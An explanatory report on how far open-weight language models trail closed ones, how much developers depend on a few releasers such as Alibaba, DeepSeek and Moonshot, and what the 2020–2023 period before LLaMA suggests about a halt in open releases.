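# If major open-weight AI releases stopped: what would happen to the spread of capability

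## What does an open-weight release give to others, and what would it mean for releases to stop?

A large language model is a program that turns its input into text, code or actions by running it through a very long list of numbers, called *weights*. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict, and eventually write, human-like text. The weights store much of what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without its maker's help.

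OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are *closed models*. Their weights stay on the developer's servers, and everyone else uses them through an app or an *API*, a paid connection between the customer's software and the model. Other companies post their models' weights online. These are *open-weight models*, and a company that publishes weights it has trained is a *releaser*. Meta helped popularize the practice with its Llama models in 2023, and companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral followed.

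Most organisations that build on AI are *trailing actors*, meaning they cannot train a leading model and depend on models that others make. If major open-weight releases stopped, trailing actors' capability might freeze, fall behind, or keep rising by some other route. The likely outcome depends first on what a release gives them.

### What a downloader has that an API customer lacks

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on private machines without sending data back to the developer. An API customer sends every request to somebody else's computers and accepts whatever changes the provider makes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also counts it as a benefit that the developer cannot alter or retire a model somebody else already holds.

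The downloader can also retrain the model. Developers first *pretrain* a model on very large amounts of text and other data, which produces a *base model*. This stage usually costs the most. All later training is *post-training*, which includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards successful attempts. The total amount of training is commonly measured in *FLOP*, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V4-Pro model. A downloader starts with the result of that training and pays only for any further training.

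The result of such further work is a *derivative model*. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes how Cisco turned a small IBM model, Granite 4.0 1B, into a cybersecurity specialist by training it on examples and then by reinforcement learning. An API customer can make only the changes that the provider offers. *Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is still possible without the stronger model's weights.

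People who download a model's weights can also keep them permanently. AISI stresses this as a danger, since users can remove the model's safeguards and share copies, and the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model. It also limits what a halt to releases could do, because companies cannot take back the models they have already published.

Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open-weight releases from open-source ones, which also include the training data and code that others need to study or repeat the work. Few well-known releases meet the open-source standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen and found none that came with the data recipe required by the usual definition of open source. A trailing actor with the weights of a strong model can therefore modify it, but generally has no instructions for making its successor.

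Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips in its most compressed form and sixteen at full precision, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Many trailing actors will therefore use the largest open models through a hosting company that has downloaded the weights. They lose some privacy this way, but they can change hosts, and the developer cannot switch the model off.

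### What the licences restrict

A licence is a contract about how a model may be used, and it does not affect whether the file works. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the notice. Custom licences add conditions, which Lambert sorts into revenue thresholds, branding rules and restrictions on use. The licences for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to the model, with a threshold of $20 million. The licence for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Lambert says the branding rules have mostly not stuck and courts have yet to test many of these terms.

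Amazon's licence for Ergo is a typical custom licence. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that it permits running, fine-tuning, modifying and redistributing the model, including commercially, subject to a use policy. Companies that sell model access as a service and belong to a group earning more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Amazon, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*. Conditions like this have little effect on a firm that adapts a model for its own work, but they do affect hosts, which trailing actors rely on if they lack the hardware to run a trillion-parameter model themselves.

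### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Size below means the number of parameters, which for practical purposes is the number of weights.

| Developer | Recent open model | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, its predecessor | Custom for Kimi K3 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | – | Custom |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Permissive (MIT) |
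| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | 27 billion | Permissive (Apache 2.0) |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo, December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | Custom |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open, 2026 | – | Custom |
| Google (US) | Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | 31 billion | Permissive (Apache 2.0) |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | about 120 billion | Permissive (Apache 2.0) |

The licence types come from Lambert, except for Amazon's. The figure for Kimi K3 comes from Scientific American, and the one for DeepSeek from gentic.news' *open weight models*. Two other American companies have also published large models, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Nvidia released the 561-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab released the 952-billion-parameter Inkling. France's Mistral also belongs on the list. Amazon (2026) included Mistral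 Large 4 among the open-weight models it compared with Ergo.

Many companies release some models openly and keep others closed. Google and OpenAI publish mid-sized models and keep their best ones closed. Alibaba also publishes models, but Epoch AI's records list Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026 and has since released an open one. When people ask what would happen if a company "stopped", they often mean that it would keep its strongest models closed but still publish smaller ones.

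### How far open models trail closed ones

The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI has probably measured it most carefully, using the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the *best open model*, the most capable one whose weights were public that day. It then found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than this open model.

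Every score carries some error, so Epoch tested whether a gap was significant by resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating the index each time. It treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. By that rule, the average lag was four months. The average difference in score was 8 ECI points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points for the period since January 2023.

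A 5% threshold favors the open model. If the open model's central estimate must be higher than the closed model's, the 2026 lag grows to six months. Epoch also warns that both figures may be too small. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best systems.

AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months covers only cyber capability. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence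 because it had fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly understated the open models' ability, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

Later estimates of how far open-weight models lag are mostly similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October 2026 and about 7 months on a visual test based on furniture assembly. The download site Hugging Face gave 2 to 5 months in its autumn report, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found the best open model 93 days behind on 3 December.

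The size of the lag is clearer than whether it is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's general lag rose by a month. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the gap between Chinese and American models widening over time. These bodies tested different skills over different periods, so their findings may not contradict one another, but they are weak evidence for any trend in the lag.

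### Three outcomes that "freeze" runs together

People who say that open capability would freeze may mean that the best open model stops improving, improves more slowly than before, or improves at the old rate after a delay. All three leave trailing actors worse off than they would have been. The three can look identical in the first few months, but they are very different after a year or two.

The lag between open and closed models would change differently in each case, starting from Raschka's 93 days. If the best open model stops improving, the lag grows by a day every day and reaches 458 days after a year. If open models improve at half the speed of closed ones, the lag grows by half a day per day and reaches about 275 days after a year. If the halt causes a single delay of, say, 84 days, the lag rises to 177 days and stays there.

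All of this concerns models whose weights people can hold themselves. Even if open weights never improve again, an actor behind the frontier can still rent a closed model through an API, on the provider's terms.

### Why one withdrawal usually costs less than it seems

The best open model is a maximum. Adding up everybody's releases would give a misleading picture, because the second-best model contributes nothing to the top score until the best one is missing. Write *c* for the capability of a released model. The best open capability at time *t* is then

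B(t) = the largest *c* among all models released by anyone up to time *t*.

Suppose one releaser stops at time T. The best open capability afterwards is

B′(t) = the larger of B(T) and the best *c* that the remaining releasers have reached by time *t*.

B′ never drops below B(T), because the old weights are still in circulation. The loss, B(t) − B′(t), can never exceed the capability gap between the company that left and the best of those that remain.

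In Raschka's December figures, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level closed models had reached 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level they had reached 177 days earlier. If these were the only two companies releasing open models, and Moonshot published nothing after 3 December while Amazon stayed 177 days behind the closed frontier, the best open score would stay at 337 until Amazon matched it 84 days later, around 25 February 2027. Open capability would then rise as fast as before, but remain 84 days behind where Moonshot would have had it. If Amazon stopped instead, the top open score would be unaffected.

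The example is smoother than reality because releases come in jumps. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights and 93 days a month later, with no change in the model. The gap between the two releasers also depends on the task. In Amazon's own runs of DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo scored 74.2. Kimi's lead was larger on a set of scientific tasks, at 35.7 to 21.3. Ergo scored higher on Amazon's private tests, but those are not neutral evidence because Amazon was testing its own model.

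The assumption most likely to fail is that the remaining releasers carry on as before. If Amazon had been learning from Moonshot's published models, it would slow down once they stopped coming, and the delay would turn into a slower rate of growth. It might instead speed up, seeing an open market. And whatever made one company stop could make its neighbours stop too, above all if the cause is a government. For that reason it helps to keep four cases apart:

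- **One company stops.** The cost is the distance to the next-best releaser, which can be tiny. In April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9. At the pace implied by Epoch's stricter estimate, 8 points in six months, that is a little over five weeks, and well inside the error on either score.
- **All Western companies stop.** On Raschka's measure a Chinese model is the best open one, so the top score would lose nothing at first. Users who cannot or will not run Chinese models would lose a great deal.
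- **All Chinese companies stop.** China's draft export controls of October 2026 make this more than a thought experiment. The December figures put the cost at 84 days, but that number rests on one American model that was two days old at the time. In Amazon's DeepSWE runs the next-best American open model after Ergo, Inkling 2 Small, scored 67.3, over ten points below Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- **Every leading releaser stops, while small models still appear.** Here there is no next-best releaser near the top, and the maximum argument promises only that existing weights remain. Small models might still catch up with them in time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less. If that held, the best open model would stand still for up to nine months or so before a small one passed it. It might well not hold, since some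 of the progress in small models may come from the large open ones that would no longer be appearing.

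## How much do developers depend on a few releasers?

If a company stops releasing open models, the best open model can fall behind by at most that company's lead over the next-best releaser. The number of developers who would notice depends instead on whose models they build on, and the company with the best open model often doesn't have the most users.

### Downloads and derivative models

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models released since ChatGPT. Their main source was Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, and they counted each request for a model's files as a download. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for the leading developers from November 2023 to July 2025, and since then they have collected the totals themselves every day. They assigned each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

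By this count, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen models, with 942 million, and Meta's Llama models, with 476 million, together made up about 70% of the total.

Derivative models show more directly what people build on. Anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can tag the model they started from, and Lambert and Brand counted these tags. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only converted to run on a personal computer. Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Alibaba's share in February 2026 was 69%, so nearly all the dependence on China in this measure is on one company. That month may have been unusually good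 for Alibaba because it released its Qwen3.5 models then, but Lambert and Brand describe its share from May 2025 onwards as 40% or more.

Neither count measures use. Automated software tests repeatedly download the same small models, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it adds only one download. Hugging Face's counts also exclude models that developers get from other sites, such as ModelScope, and derivatives that companies keep private. Lambert and Brand found the same trends in all the other usage data they had, so the direction of the trends is more reliable than the exact shares.

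The shares also depend on which models are counted. Two US House committees reported in November 2026 that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Lambert and Brand's totals, which leave out image generators and several other kinds of model, imply about 62% for the year to March 2026. The committees' figure may be lower because it covers more kinds of model.

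Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, account for about three quarters of downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. Six of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, roughly as many as all the models of Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. DeepSeek leads only among models above 250 billion parameters, where it has 47% of downloads. If Alibaba stopped publishing small models, the people who make most of the new derivatives would lose their usual supplier, even though the best open score would stay the same. That score would be lower if Moonshot stopped, but few people on Hugging Face would have to change their plans.

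Developers might replace a leading releaser fairly quickly. Mistral's models were the starting point for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's for 44% in August 2024, before Alibaba took the lead. Lambert and Brand suggest that people choose the best open model by default, which turns a small lead in performance into a large lead in use. Decent alternatives can therefore exist even when one releaser has a 69% share. In their ranking of 23 May 2026, an American model had the most downloads in every size class from 7 billion to 250 billion parameters. The ranking counts all downloads since release, which favours older models. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is fairly new, and six months after its release it had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in its class had at the same age.

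### Requests through OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American service that sends its customers' requests to many companies' models. It publishes how many *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process, go through each model. Uren (2026), citing the House committees' work, reports that 60% of OpenRouter's token requests from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

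Chinese models' share of worldwide traffic on OpenRouter has risen quickly. It averaged 11% in 2025 and has stayed above 30% every week since 8 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, about 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Much of this traffic goes to one developer, DeepSeek. Its V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion of 172 trillion tokens in the second week of October, nearly a quarter of the total, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

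Lambert and Brand give a higher share for Chinese models, 72.7% in January 2026, but they had data only for the ten most-used open models each month. Their figure is a share of open-model traffic, while the others are shares of all traffic.

OpenRouter's data are a poor guide to the whole market. They leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, which lowers the measured open share, and the House committees warn that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. They also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which raises the measured open share. Open models' share of revenue is also likely to be smaller than their share of tokens, since an OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models are 60 to 90% cheaper. If open models carried 60% of the tokens at those discounts, they would earn only 13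 to 38% of the revenue.

Heavy use of a model through a router is weak evidence that users depend on it, because switching models there can take as little as a new line in a settings file, and customers do switch. Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2-Flash model in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of the traffic in Lambert and Brand's top-ten data. DeepSeek's share in the same data fell from as much as 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January. The Decoder reported that the start-up Lindy moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, which Lindy's chief executive said saved millions. If DeepSeek released nothing more, these customers could keep using its current models until somebody offered a better one.

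### What three American companies told Congress

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months examining how and why American companies adopt Chinese models. In April 2026 they wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks*, 2026). The April letters asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what contact they had had with the developers (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026).

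All three companies handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also read written answers and records of the companies' own model tests, received classified briefings, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. The Republican chairmen published the result on 20 November.

**Airbnb** runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Uren reported that Airbnb told the committees closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Its chief executive had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap".

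DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six companies in China, IANS reported. It had put into service 25 Chinese model families that each cost it $5,000 or more to run. One of these models is part of a larger system, and DoorDash thought replacing it could take up to six months. It said it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model it sells under its own name, by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the Chinese model it was built on. Anysphere told the committees that it plans to "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

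All three companies said they choose models based on performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility, and that Chinese open models compete well on each. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. The committees did not work out what it costs a company to run an open model on its own machines, so we can't infer how much Airbnb saves from the 30-fold difference.

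Three companies are too few to show how common any of this is, and the committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The committees also chose companies whose connection to Chinese models was already known. Airbnb's chief executive had said in October 2025 that it was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026), and Anysphere had already disclosed the origin of Composer 2. The companies were also answering politicians who disapproved of their use of Chinese models, which gave them a reason to make leaving sound easy, so DoorDash's "almost immediately" deserves some caution.

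The cases are better evidence of how much public data can miss. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so their use wouldn't appear in those developers' sales figures. Composer 2 shows that even a product's customers may not know which model it was built on. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Without such disclosures, nobody outside these companies can reliably estimate private use.

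### The model they have and the model they expect next

DoorDash's six-month estimate is for removing a model, which it would have to do if the US government banned the model or if DoorDash found a serious flaw in it. A halt to new releases would not force DoorDash to remove a model, because it already has the weights.

Many uses would therefore survive a halt with little damage. Airbnb's summaries of support calls would not get worse if Alibaba stopped publishing models. Airbnb would miss any improvements from later Qwen models, but it would have time to decide whether they were worth paying a closed developer for.

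Anysphere is much more exposed. Its coding model competes with the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers can compare them on the same task. It could keep training Kimi K2.5, but its competitors would be starting from newer base models. Anysphere has an alternative that most companies lack, because SpaceX bought it in August 2026 and is developing its own Grok models with Cursor's help. A coding start-up without such an owner would need another releaser or would have to rent a model from a competitor.

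Some national AI projects depend on foreign weights in the same way. The Japanese internet company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Abeja, another Japanese company, built its model on Qwen, and so did Singapore's Sea-Lion project, which makes models for the languages of Southeast Asia. All three can keep and improve their current models even if Chinese releases stop. But models like these get most of their general ability from somebody else's pretraining. To keep up with the rest of the world, their developers would need a newer foreign base model or the money to pretrain one at home.

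Developers' dependence on the next release is harder to measure than their dependence on the current one, but the recent record shows where they expect the next one to come from. Since 2025 the strongest open models have consistently come from Chinese companies, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, published in July 2026. In the latest independent ranking the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models.

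Amazon's Ergo appeared eleven days after the committees published, and it came much closer to the best Chinese model than that ranking would suggest. It is less clear whether developers can count on a successor. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes American open releases as voluntary, one-off events that developers cannot plan around, and treats this as a chief reason they choose Chinese models. On that view, a company choosing a model to build on for several years considers its maker's release record as well as its current score.

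No one knows how many developers need the next release as badly as Anysphere does. The best clue is how long people keep building on old models. Meta released few new open models in the year before Lambert and Brand published, but its Llama models still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives. On OpenRouter, Llama's share of the top-ten traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. People who adapt a small model for a fixed job seem able to keep using an old one for a long time. Those who rent a general-purpose model by the token leave as soon as a better one appears, so a lack of new releases would affect them sooner, though they can also switch most easily to a closed model.

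## What could outsiders do before strong open models existed, from 2020 to early 2023?

Developers who lose one open model today can switch to another or pay to use a closed one. From 2020 to early 2023, they mostly had to pay to use closed models, because the companies that trained the strongest language models kept the weights private and the models people could download were far weaker. This period is the closest historical example of a world without strong open models. It only roughly resembles a halt in major open releases, because volunteers, academics and Meta all published models during that time.

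### Renting GPT-3

OpenAI (2020) opened an API to GPT-3, its new 175-billion-parameter model, on 11 June 2020 as a private beta that outsiders had to apply to join. It gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would help pay for its research, most organisations could not afford to run models that large, and an API would let it cut off people who misused the models.

Customers also had to pass an OpenAI review before launching a product. OpenAI asked what the application did, who would use it and how open-ended it was. It considered products that let people generate any text they liked especially easy to misuse, and favoured safeguards such as length limits, filters and a human checking the output. A developer with a working product could therefore have to narrow it or drop it.

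Many companies accepted these terms. The early testers included Reddit, the study site Quizlet, the legal research company Casetext and the companion chatbot Replika, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. By September, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications for access. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that more than 300 apps were running on the model, together producing about 4.5 billion words a day. By then, tens of thousands of developers were building on the API. Many of them were probably just experimenting, so the review may not explain why there were so few finished apps.

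Researchers had a harder time. Tens of thousands of them applied to OpenAI's academic programme, which began with what OpenAI called "a very limited number" of researchers. Those who got access couldn't always tell what they were testing. In *OPT*, the paper on Meta's replica of GPT-3, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce one of GPT-3's published results through the API, and they suspected that the API's safety controls had affected GPT-3's score on a hate-speech test. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) skipped some comparisons with GPT-3 because they could not afford the API fees.

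OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 on 18 November 2021, 17 months after the beta began (OpenAI, 2021). It still banned some uses, including adult content and political campaigning, and developers in countries such as Cuba, Iran and Russia still had no access, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). Developers elsewhere could now use GPT-3 without training anything, and could fine-tune it on their own examples through the API. Counting API access, outsiders therefore had more capability than the models they could download gave them. But they had to accept OpenAI's rules, and they had no access to the stronger models that DeepMind and Google trained in 2021 and 2022 and kept in-house.

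### The open models before LLaMA

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online, set out to build something like GPT-3 that anyone could download. It released GPT-Neo in March 2021 and GPT-J in May 2021, both under permissive licences, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). It trained both models on the Pile, a text collection it had assembled from 22 sources. EleutherAI also published the Pile, which commercial developers then used. The makers of Jurassic-1, a closed model, told Black and colleagues that they had used the Pile in training.

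GPT-NeoX-20B followed in 2022. EleutherAI trained it on 96 data-centre GPUs, with hardware from the cloud company CoreWeave. The group could not afford to search for good training settings at that size, so it estimated them from the settings OpenAI had published for GPT-3. OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's weights, but its fairly detailed description of the training was very useful to people trying to copy the model.

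Meta had far more hardware. It trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs and published a logbook of the process. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Anyone could download the OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply to Meta for OPT-175B and accept a non-commercial licence. Zhang and colleagues thought the technology was "premature for commercial deployment".

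BigScience, a large research collaboration, released BLOOM in July 2022. Lambert counts it as fully open because the weights, data and code were all public. It had 176 billion parameters, according to *BLOOM* (2022), which made it slightly larger than GPT-3.

The table below adds Meta's LLaMA, which ended the period. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering the humanities, science and social science, on which guessing scores about 25%. The scores come from *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on the model. The date for GPT-3 is that of its API, and the date for GPT-NeoX-20B is that of its paper.

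| Model | Date | Months after the GPT-3 API | Parameters | Who could get the weights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 0 | 175 billion | Not published | 43.9 |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 9 | 2.7 billion | Anyone | – |
| GPT-J | May 2021 | 11 | 6 billion | Anyone | – |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | April 2022 | 22 | 20 billion | Anyone | 33.6 |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 | 175 billion | Approved researchers | – |
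| BLOOM | July 2022 | 25 | 176 billion | Anyone | – |
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 32 | 13 billion | Approved researchers, until the leak | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 32 | 65 billion | Approved researchers, until the leak | 63.4 |

### How long it took to match GPT-3

Matching GPT-3 in size took 23 months if OPT-175B counts, and 25 if the weights have to be available to everyone.

Matching GPT-3 in quality took between 23 and 32 months, depending on the test. Zhang and colleagues gave OPT-175B 16 standard language tasks without any worked examples. It roughly matched GPT-3 on ten, did worse on three, and gave erratic results on the other three. On that evidence, the gap closed in May 2022. But many of these were short tests of reading and common sense, and OPT-175B was clumsy to use. Given an instruction, it tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of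 carrying it out. It also got stuck repeating itself.

MMLU is harder, and the open models of early 2022 did badly on it. GPT-NeoX-20B scored about ten points below GPT-3, and the 30-billion-parameter OPT scored 26.1, barely better than guessing. Black and colleagues describe GPT-NeoX-20B's results on this test as "dominant" compared with GPT-3, but they probably meant the GPT-3 models closer to it in size.

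Two models reached GPT-3's MMLU score before LLaMA did. GLM, from China's Tsinghua University, scored 44.8 in 2022. Flan-T5-XXL, a model with only 11 billion parameters whose weights Google released that October, scored 55.1. Google had fine-tuned it on a large collection of written tasks, which may have helped it more on an exam than in general use. LLaMA-13B is the safest model to count as the first real match, because it beat GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks in Touvron and colleagues' paper without any such fine-tuning. By that measure, the delay between GPT-3 and an open match was 32 months.

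LLaMA-65B's score of 63.4 lies between those of two closed DeepMind models, Gopher (60.0, published in December 2021) and Chinchilla (67.5, published in March 2022). On this one test, the best open model was therefore 11 to 14 months behind closed models when LLaMA appeared. Most estimates for 2026 put the lag at three to seven months, though they use different tests.

Lack of money explains only part of the 32 months. Much of the delay was spent waiting for somebody to work out a better training method and publish it. Meta used about 809,000 GPU-hours to train OPT-175B, which failed to match GPT-3, and about 135,000 on the same type of chip to train LLaMA-13B, which succeeded. The failed attempt therefore used six times as much computing. OPT-175B copied GPT-3's design, with many parameters and relatively little text. In 2022, DeepMind showed that a smaller model trained on more text does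 better for the same amount of computing. Meta took this further with LLaMA, training the 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, while OPT's entire training dataset had contained about 180 billion.

### What people built on the weaker models

The small open models were good enough for some jobs. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction, made its early models by fine-tuning GPT-Neo and GPT-J. OpenAI's reviewers worried about products for open-ended story writing, so a company selling one had a strong reason to hold its own model weights, even if the model was worse than OpenAI's.

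Research benefited more clearly. Black and colleagues list several papers that relied on earlier open releases, including work on how much of their training text language models memorise and how removing duplicate text protects privacy. Researchers didn't need the best model for this work, but they did need to look inside a model or compare its output with the training data, and they could do neither through OpenAI's API.

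Outsiders had more trouble with general assistants. Stanford researchers wrote in March 2023 that academics had struggled to study instruction-following models, because "there is no easily accessible model that comes close in capabilities" to OpenAI's. GPT-NeoX-20B had been available for about a year, but running it required two high-end gaming cards or one professional card, and fine-tuning it required significantly more hardware.

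### LLaMA and its leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to the files, and anyone willing to ignore the licence could download them. Under this report's definition, the leak made LLaMA an open-weight model.

The leak let more people experiment with LLaMA's weights, though it didn't improve the best weights available, since Meta had already given these to researchers. The programmer Willison (2023) wrote on 13 March that things speed up once people can experiment for themselves. He thought LLaMA's biggest weakness was that Meta had not trained it to follow instructions. A base model like this continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions.

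### How Stanford made Alpaca

Stanford published a fix for this weakness on the same day. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models. Writing that many by hand would have been slow and expensive. The team instead gave text-davinci-003 175 human-written examples to imitate and generated the full set for less than $500 in API fees. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

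Meta used 82,432 GPU-hours to pretrain LLaMA-7B, while the Stanford group used only 24 to fine-tune it. At the price the group paid, at most about $4 per GPU-hour, pretraining the same model would have cost up to about $340,000, and pretraining the 65-billion-parameter version up to a little over $4 million.

Five of the student authors compared Alpaca's and text-davinci-003's answers to the same requests, such as writing an email, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

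This result is limited evidence that the two models were equally good. With only 179 comparisons, the true rate at which these judges preferred Alpaca could plausibly be from 43% to 58%. The judges had also built Alpaca, and the requests were easy enough that differences in knowledge would rarely show. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was small and narrow. They also noted that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003 did, and in one example it got the capital of Tanzania wrong.

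Other people quickly made Alpaca cheaper to use. Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, published a version called Alpaca-LoRA that could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

### How Vicuna improved on it

Students and professors at Berkeley and several other universities released Vicuna on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how they collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. These were longer than Alpaca's examples and included follow-up questions. The team fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them for a day on eight GPUs, which cost about $300.

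Vicuna's developers wrote 80 questions with GPT-4's help, ten in each of eight categories, and had GPT-4 score each answer in a pair out of ten. GPT-4 scored Vicuna higher than Alpaca and plain LLaMA on more than 90% of the questions, and at least as high as ChatGPT on 45%. Vicuna's total score was 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, which was the basis for the famous claim that it had "90%" of ChatGPT's quality.

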